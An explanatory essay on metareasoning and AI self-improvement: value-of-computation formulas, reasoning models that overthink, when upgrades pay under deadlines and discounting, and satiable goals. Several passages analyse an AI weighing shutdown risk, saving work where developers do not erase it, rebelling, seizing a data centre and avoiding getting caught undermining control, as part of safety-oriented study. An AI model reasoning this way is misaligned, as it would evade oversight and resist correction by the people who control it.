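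In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Type II rationality counts that delay against the program, so a decent move made in time is better than a perfect one made too late.

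### The value of a step of thinking

Russell and Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which thinking to do and when to stop. It relies on the value of computation, which is the expected gain from a further step of thinking, minus what the step costs:

VOC(s) = E[U′(a′) − U′(a)] − C(s)

Here s is a step of thinking, such as examining one more line of play, and C(s) is the utility the agent gives up by taking it. The action a is the one the agent would choose now. U′ is the agent's estimates of utility after the step, and a′ is the action that looks best by those estimates. E is the average over the step's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each one is. If any step has a positive value, the agent takes the one with the highest value, then calculates again. Otherwise it acts.

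Suppose a chess program must choose between moves A and B. A win is worth 100 points and a loss 0. The program estimates A at 55 and B at 50, and it has time for at most two steps of deeper analysis of B. Each step uses clock time, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2 points. The first step is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate for B by 14 points, and the second by 12.

| Current estimates | What the next step would show | Expected gain | Value of computation | Decision |
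|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 55, B 50 | B is worth 64 or 36 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Take the step |
| A 55, B 64 | B is worth 76 or 52 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Stop and play B |
| A 55, B 36 | B is worth 48 or 24 | 0 | −2 | Stop and play A |

If the first step raises B to 64, the program plays B and gains 9 over playing A. If B falls to 36, it plays A, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5, which is more than the 2 points of utility lost by taking the step, so the step is worth taking. The program should then stop thinking, whichever result it got. If B is at 64, another step could still change the choice, but the expected gain would be less than 2. If B is at 36, no result could make B better than A. Thinking for one step raises the program's expected utility from 55 to 57.5.

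The formula uses the new estimates to value both actions because raising a move's estimate gains nothing if the program would have played that move anyway. Suppose a step examined A instead and raised its estimate from 55 to 65. The position would look better, but the program would still play A, so the step would gain nothing. If the step lowered A to 45, the program would gain 5 by switching to B.

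Russell and Wefald tested the method on the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their program took search steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard algorithm that skips branches that cannot affect the choice, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way.

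### Stopping too early

An agent that uses the formula treats each step as if it were the last. It can therefore stop thinking far too soon when several steps together would change its choice but no single step would.

Suppose a win is worth 100 and the chess program can either play A, which is worth 55, or sacrifice a knight. The sacrifice wins unless either of two defences works, and each has an independent 50% chance of working, so the sacrifice is worth 25. The time spent checking one defence reduces the final value by 2. If that defence works, the sacrifice is worth 0. If it doesn't, the sacrifice is worth 50, still less than A. The program would play A either way, so the formula gives the check a value of −2 and the program stops thinking.

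Checking both defences is a good idea, however. There is a 25% chance that neither works, and the program then gains 45 by playing the sacrifice, so the expected gain is 11.25. The program needs the second check only if the first defence fails, so checking reduces the expected gain by an average of 3, to 8.25.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the one-step rule may stop thinking earlier than the best possible policy would, but never later. In their simulations with 25 options, the one-step rule did poorly because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. A rule that considered any number of further steps, but only about one option at a time, did best of those they compared.

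*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) defines the value of a step more fully, adding the gain from thinking in the best way afterwards and subtracting a penalty for all that further thinking. This definition gives the right answer for the knight sacrifice, but the agent must consider every course its thinking might take, which can be far more work than the original problem.

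There is also a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the knight example, assuming there is nothing more to learn about A, this limit is 11.25 / 2, or about 5.6 steps. The best plan takes 1.5 on average. Some problems have no fixed maximum number of steps, because the results can keep cancelling each other out, but the chance of continuing shrinks exponentially as the steps add up.

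In other problems, there is a limit to how much an agent should think. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. If success is worth 1 and each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. If each simulation reduces it by 0.001, the limit is 247. So if the loss from each step of thinking falls to a tenth, an agent may have good reason to do about ten times as much thinking.

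Hay and colleagues also tested their approach on the board game Go with a small 9×9 board. They changed a strong program, Pachi, to stop simulating games when another simulation seemed to have too little value, and to save the unused simulations for later moves. With a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64% of its games against the ordinary one. The changes helped most at intermediate budgets. When the program had few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and when it had many, the saved ones added little.

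### Deciding how to decide

If an agent should consider the resources it uses to think, it should also consider the resources it uses to decide how much to think. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described someone who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. Expected utility theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could take such costs into account without running into a paradox.

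*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives a similar example. An agent can take $100, or choose an option that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has all the information it needs but may not know which option is better. It could test the number on a computer, but it may not know how long that will take. It could first buy a book of algorithms, but it would have to decide whether the book is worth buying. At every level, choosing well seems to require another choice. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats this regress as a reason to think that metareasoning cannot adequately model bounded rationality.

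In everyday life, people eventually stop deliberating about how to decide. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) frames the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

Lipman's answer is for theorists who want to model a limited agent. He starts with the agent's possible actions, adds the ways it could think about them, then the ways it could think about that thinking, and so on. He proves that if this continues long enough (in general, beyond any finite number of levels), it reaches a set of options to which another level adds nothing. The agent can then pick the option in this set that seems best to it. Lipman does not suggest that the agent works through the levels itself. Thorstad doubts that the resulting problem has much to do with the ones limited agents face, since each level is much harder to think about than the last and the benefits soon diminish.

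Another answer, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is to stop at some level and settle for an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that this does not escape the regress, because deciding what counts as good enough may itself take thought. He instead judges the action, the thinking behind it and the choice of how to think separately, each by whether it was the best available. At a high level, the best option may be to do nothing, because thinking there would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

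An agent can be right to think briefly even when this makes it choose badly. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad argues that their answer and reasoning are both wrong, but that they may still have been right to rely on a quick method. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so anyone who divides their effort sensibly will sometimes make mistakes like this.

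Thorstad explains when it is reasonable to stop thinking, but a programmer must still build an agent that stops. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) look for the best way to divide limited time between metareasoning, which is planning how to solve a problem, and solving it. Callaway and colleagues used a method that learns which computations to choose. It came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem, and it was still useful in an emergency management scenario after they counted the time that metareasoning took.

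Russell and Subramanian consider programs instead of single decisions. They point out that finding the best way to think about one decision is often harder than making the decision. But a program will face many decisions, so its designers can work out once how it should use its time. For example, they can set a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead in every game. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. The designers still have to decide how long to search for a good program, so the regress remains, but a search that would be absurdly long for one decision may be reasonable when its result is used for many.

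### Paying once for better thinking

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can improve itself because, as Omohundro argued, a lasting improvement helps with every later decision it affects. The improvement therefore pays when

n × g > C

where n is the number of those later decisions, g the average gain per decision and C the cost of the improvement.

Suppose the chess program from the first example gets a faster processor, which reduces the utility lost to each step of thinking from 2 to 1. The first step is now worth 3.5 instead of 2.5. Half the time, that step raises B to 64. A second step is then worth 0.5, so the program takes it, whereas with the old processor it would have stopped. Thinking now adds 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75 to the program's expected utility, up from 2.5, so the processor is worth 1.25 for each decision of this kind.

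If the processor costs 50, it breaks even after 40 such decisions.

| Decisions still to come | Total gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | −37.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 250 | 200 |

The processor costs forty times what it adds to a single decision, so no single decision would justify buying it. But an agent with 200 such decisions ahead should want it, whatever its final goal, unless it has a better use for the 50. An agent with only ten left should keep its old processor and think carefully about each decision.

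Both g and n are easy to overestimate. The gain g should compare the best the program can do with each processor. The new processor adds 3.75 per decision compared with not thinking at all, but the program could already gain 2.5 by thinking with its old one, so g is only 1.25. Using 3.75 would make the new processor seem to break even after 14 decisions. Similarly, n should count only close choices like this one. If one move in five is such a choice, the program has to play 200 moves to face 40 of them. The formula also ignores when the gains arrive, which matters if the agent has a deadline or values later results less.

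A better rule for deciding when to stop thinking is also a cognitive enhancement. If the program in the chess example always used both steps, its expected utility would be 0.5 × 65.5 + 0.5 × 55 − 4 = 56.25. The 65.5 is the average of 76 and 55, the two values a second step could leave it with once B reaches 64. Stopping after one step would give 57.5, so learning when to stop would be worth 1.25 per decision, as much as the faster processor, without any new hardware.

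### Reasoning models that think too long

Many language models, known as reasoning models, now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning uses more computing power and makes the user wait, so the stopping problem applies to these models. Longer reasoning generally improves their answers, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which it made the answers worse.

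The researchers tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the developers of open-weight models in two ways. First, they asked a model to reason for a set number of tokens, from zero to thousands, or chose the low, medium or high reasoning setting on OpenAI's models. Second, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

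The simplest task was to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, when the question also included irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The answer was always 2. Each kind of distraction appeared in 2,500 questions.

| Distraction | Model | Who set the length | Accuracy as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability statements | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers or model | Nearly 100% to about 85–90% |
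| Five probability statements | DeepSeek R1 | Model | 70% to 30% |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers | Nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Python code | OpenAI o3 | Researchers | Rose, but from a lower level |

The fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning caused the mistakes, because it appeared only when the model set its own reasoning length. A model may write more because it is already confused, and the confusion could then cause both the length and the mistake. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning about the same questions.

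Gema and colleagues also gave the models 200 logic puzzles that require combining many clues to work out, for example, which position the designer is in. When the models chose how long to reason, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse in their longer answers. In the shortest answers, the models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed earlier deductions. When the researchers set the length, the results were more mixed. As they raised it, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered.

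In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. The extra reasoning did not make its predictions more accurate, but showing it 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely corrected the shift.

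These tasks were meant to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed highly accurate when they reasoned for longer, so the experiments do not show that less thinking is usually better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

The results show that the gain from a step of thinking can be negative even before accounting for the time and computing power it uses. As with free information, this cannot happen if the agent's new estimates are right on average, but it can if thinking makes them worse. Using more computing power to reason longer may harm such an agent, while better reasoning would help it.

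To stop thinking in time, a model must also recognise which questions are easy. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One described a room where the chance that two people shared a birthday was 50.7%, then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant material, probably because the extra material hid the resemblance.

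Developers can also train a model to stop sooner. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a method for models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model trained with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, showed no clear benefit from longer reasoning. The new method also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, and accuracy then rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. With an added penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, and the reasoning at that peak was much shorter, at about 35 to 40 tokens.

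A gain of 0.6 percentage points is too small to prove much about accuracy. The reduction in length is more useful, because the model got at least similar results with less computation. Like C(s) in the formula, the penalty makes each unnecessary piece of reasoning count against the model during training. If the penalty is too high, the model may learn to stop too early, like the chess program that never checked both defences. Training happens once and affects every later answer, so it is a lasting enhancement in the sense used here, although the developers, not the model, chose it.

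## Improving first or acting now: deadlines and discounting

The rule for when a faster chess processor is worth adding doesn't account for time. An agent that stops work to improve itself has to make up the lost work before its goal is out of reach or the results are no longer worth much.

### The longest improvement worth making

Suppose the AI in charge of the paperclip factory makes 1,000 clips a day, and the factory will close in 100 days. The AI can stop production to rewrite its scheduling program, and will then make 2,000 clips a day. If the rewrite takes 40 days, the AI makes 120,000 clips in the remaining 60 days, more than the 100,000 it would make without the rewrite. If the rewrite takes 60 days, the AI makes only 80,000.

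In general, let T be the horizon, the length of time over which the agent's actions can still serve its goal. Let d be the time the improvement takes and g the factor by which it multiplies output. Carrying on brings T days' worth of ordinary output, and improving first brings g(T − d). Improving first is better when

g(T − d) > T, or equivalently d < T(1 − 1/g)

| Improvement | Longest time worth spending on it | With 100 days left |
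|---|---|---|
| 10% more output | 9% of the horizon | 9 days |
| 50% more | 33% | 33 days |
| Twice as much | 50% | 50 days |
| Ten times as much | 90% | 90 days |

A small gain justifies only a short pause in an agent's work, and even a tenfold gain cannot justify spending all the remaining time on improvement. An upgrade that makes sense for an agent with a year left can therefore be a mistake for one with the same goal and only a week left.

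### Discounting later results

Many agents have no deadline but care less about results that come later. For an agent with a discount rate r, a clip made t years from now is worth e^(−rt) times as much as one made today, where e is about 2.718. An agent that makes one unit a year forever gets a total value of 1/r. If it spends d years improving first, it gets g × e^(−rd) / r. So the improvement pays when

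g × e^(−rd) > 1, or equivalently d < (ln g)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Improvement | Longest time worth spending at 5% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more output | 1.9 years | 10 weeks |
| Twice as much | 13.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Ten times as much | 46 years | 4.6 years |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a result loses half its value in just under 14 years. Doubled output that starts then is worth as much as ordinary output that starts now, so the agent should not wait longer than that to double its output. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a useful technology undeveloped.

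An agent with both a deadline and a discount rate should spend less time on improving itself than it could with either alone. With 20 years left and no discounting, it can spend up to 10 years on a doubling. A 5% discount rate reduces this to about 7.6 years.

As a deadline approaches, fewer improvements are worth making. By contrast, an agent with a constant discount rate and no deadline judges improvements by the same test every year, because it discounts the future effort as much as the future gain. Bostrom uses this to argue that discounting need never end an agent's expansion.

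#### The risk of being stopped

Suppose the AI does not discount future output, but its developers may shut it down or replace it at any time, at a constant rate h. The chance that it is still running after t years is e^(−ht). This reduces its expected output just as discounting at rate h would, so an agent that also discounts at rate r should use r + h as its discount rate. If r is 5% a year and h is 45%, which means a 36% chance of being stopped within the first year, the AI should wait at most 1.4 years for a doubling, compared with almost 14 years if there were no risk of being stopped.

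Replacing an AI does not always stop its work. Bostrom points out that software agents could make exact duplicates of themselves, so an agent may have little reason to care which copy survives. If the developers replace the AI with a version that keeps its goal and its better scheduling program, the work continues, so the risk of that replacement adds nothing to r.

An upgrade may also change the risk of shutdown. Say a patient AI faces a 10% annual rate of being shut down, and so can expect to produce ten years' worth of output. An upgrade that takes a year and doubles its output raises this to about 18. But if the upgrade alarms the developers and the rate rises to 25% afterwards, the AI can expect only about 7, so it should not upgrade.

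### Several improvements in a row

Suppose the factory's AI has 100 days left and four possible upgrades, each of which stops production for 10 days. One doubles output, and the others add 50%, 25% and 10%.

| Upgrades made | Clips a day | Days left to work | Total clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| One | 2,000 | 90 | 180,000 |
| Two | 3,000 | 80 | 240,000 |
| Three | 3,750 | 70 | 262,500 |
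| Four | 4,125 | 60 | 247,500 |

The AI should make three upgrades and then spend 70 days only producing clips. A fourth upgrade would increase the total number of clips only if the AI had more than 110 days left when it started the upgrade.

It should also make all three upgrades before it does any work. If a plan has the AI work for 20 days and then spend 10 days doubling its daily output, it can do the upgrade first instead. Both orders take 30 days, but upgrading first produces 40,000 clips in that time instead of 20,000, and nothing after day 30 changes. Discounting does not change this order, because an upgrade that passes the discounting test is worth making before any amount of work. Similarly, in the economist Yoram Ben-Porath's model of human learning, most of the learning happens early in life.

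If each upgrade also speeds up work on the next, the AI has more reason to start early. With a program 3.75 times as fast, the fourth upgrade would take under three days, so the AI should make that one too.

An agent may have to earn the resources it needs to improve itself. *Cookie Clicker* (2018) studies the fastest way to reach a target number of cookies in the browser game of the same name, where players spend cookies on items that produce more cookies. It proves that if the best plan's next step is to buy an item, the player should buy it as soon as they have enough cookies. The best plan therefore has a buying phase followed by a waiting phase with no more purchases.

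The factory's AI can make the same calculation. Suppose its goal is to stockpile 10,000 clips, it makes 100 a day, and it can trade 1,000 clips for a machine that adds 50 a day. Without the machine, it needs 100 days. If it buys the machine on day 10, it finishes on day 77. If it waits until day 40, it finishes on day 87.

### Fetching the milk

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that the agent has no need to enhance its own cognition, and that doing so would be irrational because it would only keep the person waiting.

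For a single task like this, the horizon is the length of the task. If the errand takes 30 minutes, an upgrade that makes the agent 10% faster is worth making only if it takes less than about 2.7 minutes. Gallow is right that the errand rules out anything that amounts to a research programme, but it does not rule out every enhancement. Downloading a better map in ten seconds could easily be worthwhile.

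Gallow warns against assuming that upgrades have only small downsides for a superintelligence. The warning is sound when the downside is effort or money. It is weaker when the downside is time, because an agent in a hurry cares how many minutes an upgrade takes, and a more capable agent may need fewer. Even so, only the ratio of upgrade time to task time matters. An agent that does both twice as fast has no more reason to upgrade than before.

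### Waiting for better tools

Sometimes an agent can get an improvement simply by waiting for other people to make it. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, asked when astronomers should put off a long calculation and buy a faster computer later. They assumed that the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, then waiting s months and starting on a new one takes

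s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months in all. Waiting helps only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter job finishes earliest if it starts at once, because a month's wait saves less than a month of computing. For a job of 41.2 months, it is best to wait for 12 and then compute for 26, which saves 3.25 months. By the same formula, a ten-year job should start after about 40 months and would finish in under five and a half years.

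Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked the same question about a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, starts from a speed of 150 kilometres per second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years and faster ships would overtake the travellers on the way. If travellers always expect to be overtaken, nobody has a reason to leave, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap. But he found that with steady growth there is a best time to leave. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he puts the best wait at about 635 years if growth continues at 1.4% a year, followed by a trip of 145 years. Those travellers would arrive after 780 years, while any who waited about 690 years for a ship that could make the trip in 100 would arrive after 790.

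Kennedy (2013) later explained that the 1.4% is growth in power, not speed. A ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so its speed would grow only about half as fast and double roughly every 100 years. Starting from a slower speed, he then calculated a wait of 967 years and a trip of 144 years. The slower start lengthened the wait by centuries but barely changed the trip, because the best time to leave is when the trip takes about 1.44 times as long as speed takes to double. The 26 months in Gottbrath and colleagues' result comes from the same multiple.

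Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the space probe Voyager 1, though he does not claim that this will continue. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applies the incentive trap to training AI models, where developers can wait for better chips and algorithms before starting.

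| What improves | Time to double | Longest job that should start at once |
|---|---|---|
| Computers (Gottbrath and colleagues) | 18 months | 26 months |
| Spacecraft speed (Kennedy) | About 100 years | About 145 years |
| Spacecraft speed (Heller) | 15 years | 21.6 years |
| AI chips alone (Epoch AI) | About 2.5 years | 3.55 years |
| AI chips and algorithms (Epoch AI) | About 6 months | 8.6 months |

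The last figure is uncertain, ranging from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and is more a limit than a prediction. A comment on *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, which tests Epoch AI's model, defends the limit but adds that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

All these calculations depend on a forecast. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same reasoning to scientific simulations, warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the 18 months, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If someone postpones the 41.2-month job by a year and computing power doubles only every 36 months, the job finishes after about 44.7 months, later than if it had started at once.

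Progress by others also makes an agent's own upgrades less valuable. If a new model is due in six months and will include the same improvement, the agent's upgrade can help for six months at most, however long its goal lasts. But somebody has to build the new model. One reader of Centauri Dreams recalled a computation that took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and that a three-year-old $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. The reader added that waiting only works for people who are not making the hardware, and that the reader would have learned nothing from the computation without writing and testing the code in 1982.

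### Improving without stopping

That last remark suggests that an agent can improve by working. The factory's AI may learn which machines jam only by running them, so if it tried to do all its improving before starting work, it would have little information to learn from.

An agent may also be able to improve while it works. Let c be the share of ordinary output that it gives up each day while the improvement is going on, so that c is 1 if production stops. The improvement pays when the extra output afterwards exceeds what the agent gave up:

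(g − 1)(T − d) > c × d, or equivalently d < T × (g − 1)/(g − 1 + c)

| Improvement | Longest time worth spending if work stops | If a tenth of output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more output | 9% of the horizon | 50% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 91% |

Small improvements benefit most from being made alongside production. A 10% gain justifies at most nine days of stopped production, but up to 50 days of work on the side.

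A software agent could keep working while it improves by making a copy of itself, which upgrades the program while the original runs the factory. This helps only if the copy uses capacity that would otherwise do little. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 clips a day and has 100 days left, and an upgrade that doubles its output needs 10 days of its full capacity. If the AI stops production until the upgrade is done, it makes 180,000 clips. If it uses half its capacity for the upgrade and half for production, the upgrade takes 20 days. It makes 10,000 clips in that time and 160,000 afterwards, for a total of 170,000. Both plans give up 10 days' worth of production, but splitting the capacity delays the higher output by 10 days.

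An agent that calculates pi faces a trade-off between improving itself and pursuing its goal, because any processor working on a better algorithm could be producing digits instead. In a factory where wire-bending machines limit output, a server that has finished the week's schedule may be free to work on improvements. Doing both in parallel therefore weakens the trade-off most for agents whose progress is limited by something other than thinking.

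### Agents with short jobs

Developers often give AI systems bounded jobs, such as fixing a fault in a program. If a system cares only about a job that will take it eight hours, it should spend at most four hours on anything that doubles its speed and about 44 minutes on anything that adds 10%. Training a better version of itself would take too long, but it might spend ten minutes writing a tool to check its work. If this describes AI systems well, those with short jobs have much less reason to pursue ambitious self-improvement, however capable they are.

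A system with a short job may still plan far ahead, however. A person who fetches milk every morning would gladly spend an hour finding a better route. Similarly, an AI that cares about how well its company's software works overall looks far beyond any one repair. If a new tool would make 10,000 later eight-hour jobs each take 1% less time, it would save 800 hours, and a copy of the AI that gave up its whole job to write the tool would have used its time well.

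Caring about later jobs gives an AI a reason to improve itself first only if the improvement lasts until those jobs. If the developers erase everything it has written at the end of each job, a better tool is worth no more to an AI that cares about the next 10,000 jobs than to one that cares only about the present job. The AI might then have a reason to save its work somewhere the developers do not erase, if doing so takes little time and is unlikely to get it shut down. Developers who rely on short jobs to limit self-improvement therefore need to know both what the AI wants and what it carries over from one job to the next.

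## Goals that can be fully met

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully meet, after which more of anything adds no value. A deadline alone doesn't make a goal satiable, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday still wants every clip it can make before then. If the AI in charge of the paperclip factory only has to fill one order, it might seem to have no use for a better mind once the order is ready.

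Developers can limit an agent's goals or actions in several ways, but each can still leave the agent with a different reason to improve itself.

| Limit | Instruction to the factory's AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capped quantity | Make 32 paperclips | The AI can try to become more certain that there are 32 |
| Deadline | Make as many as you can by Friday | An early enough upgrade can still pay |
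| Threshold on expected utility | Choose any plan that you expect to yield at least 32 | A plan that includes an upgrade may be just as acceptable |
| Limit on effort or side effects | Make paperclips, but use little energy and change little else | The AI may get work done in ways the limit doesn't count |

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that even the goal of making 32 paperclips could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. Once it has made the clips, an agent that maximises expected utility can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent will keep checking, and acquiring the means to check, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The argument also applies to cognitive enhancement, because better sensors, faster processors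 and sharper reasoning about possible errors would make the checks more reliable.

Bostrom adds the condition that further checking has no relevant downside for the agent. Suppose the AI has made its 32 clips and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong with them. Each round of checking uses a better method than the last, and because the AI corrects any fault it finds, each round cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. Each round also loses the AI one millionth of the goal's value.

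| Round | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain, in millionths of the goal's value | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.9 | 1 | No |

The AI should stop checking after three rounds. If checking had no downside, another round would always be worth doing. All the rounds after the third would together add only one millionth of the goal's value, but an agent with nothing better to do would still have reason to pursue that gain.

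The remaining doubt also limits what an upgrade can be worth. Before the first check, even a perfect upgrade could add no more than a thousandth of the goal's value. Suppose better inspection software would cut the value lost in each round of checking to a tenth. The AI would then do four rounds instead of three and gain 3.5 millionths of the goal's value, so it should install the software only if installing it loses less than that. An AI that has not yet made its clips, and has only a 60% chance of succeeding, could have a much stronger reason to upgrade.

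An AI that wants nothing except 32 paperclips has no other use for the factory's computers, or for anyone else's, so it doesn't matter to the AI how much computing or electricity its checks use. A risk to the order does matter. If a round of checking has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ruining the order, perhaps by alarming people who can stop the AI, the AI has to weigh that risk against the benefit of checking. Looking again through the factory's own camera adds almost no such risk, but seizing a data centre to check more thoroughly adds a lot. Bostrom's condition is therefore most likely to hold for small, unobtrusive checks, or for an agent so powerful that nobody can stop it.

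A real program might also stop because it rounds tiny gains down to zero, or because working out whether to check again takes more effort than the check is worth. Developers could not rely on this, since a more precise program would keep checking.

### When only part of a goal is satiable

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a diver fights for air when the equipment fails but doesn't keep an ever-growing stockpile of oxygen at home. But the same person may want to improve the world without limit, which would make their preferences as a whole insatiable. An AI with many goals would also be insatiable if even one of them could always use more resources. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and build defences in case anyone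 tried to paint it blue.

This shows that an agent could always find some use for more resources, but not how much it would risk to get them. Suppose the factory's AI gets 0.999 of its utility from filling the order and up to 0.001 from making extra clips. Once it has filled the order, a completely safe upgrade that helps it make extra clips is still worthwhile. But if the upgrade carries a chance of losing everything, the AI should refuse it when that chance is above 1 in 1,000, because it would be risking the 0.999 it already has to gain at most 0.001.

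Two proposals from 2026 would use this kind of caution to make AI systems safer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs so that each further unit of money or computing power matters less to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. One of its examples gives an AI with w dollars a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Suppose such an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their quantity, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe.

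By the same formula, an AI that already has $394 has a utility of about 0.98, so unlimited wealth would add only 0.02. It should refuse an upgrade with more than about a 2% chance of leaving it with nothing. A safe upgrade would still attract it a little, because the curve never becomes completely flat. Forethought accepts that the scheme would fail with an AI that was nearly certain its rebellion would succeed.

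Diminishing utility does not seem enough to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to be sure it has done its task, though a reader of Forethought's newsletter thought it would be. In Bostrom's example, the returns to checking already diminish steeply, and the AI stops only when a check has a drawback or risk that outweighs the gain.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI almost everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If an AI wanted high scores for its work, for instance, they could give it those scores. The danger is that the AI may also have more ambitious goals. If easily satisfied preferences made up 90% of its motivation and ambitious ones 10%, satisfying the easy ones would leave the ambitious ones to determine most of its choices, although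 it would still have a reason to avoid getting caught.

Forethought sketches ways to train risk-averse AIs and recommends that companies begin testing them. Redwood's post reports only an informal trial with Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one attempt, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 more if it completed its task. In the other, it rejected both options. Neither proposal offers evidence that an AI with satisfied preferences would lose interest in improving itself.

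### Plans that are good enough

Simon's satisficer stops looking when it finds an acceptable option, like a traveller who books the first hotel that meets their requirements. The version that matters most in debates about AI accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the factory's AI accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of filling the order. It has a 95% chance if it starts work at once and a 99% chance if it upgrades itself first. Both plans pass, so the threshold gives the AI no reason to prefer either.

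A satisficer above its threshold therefore has no reason either to improve itself or to avoid doing so. Whether it upgrades depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds and considers simple plans first, it will probably start work without upgrading. If it picks at random and 70 of its 100 acceptable plans include an upgrade, it will upgrade 70% of the time.

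If the AI had only an 80% chance by starting at once, it would have to find a better plan, and an upgrade might be the easiest one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect too little food and reliable ones when they expect enough. An AI below its threshold might similarly gamble on an upgrade it would otherwise have no reason to risk. The paper also shows that, in one model of satisficing, exploration does not settle down when the satisfaction level is too high. An agent with an unreachable threshold is never satisfied, so the threshold does little to limit its search for improvements.

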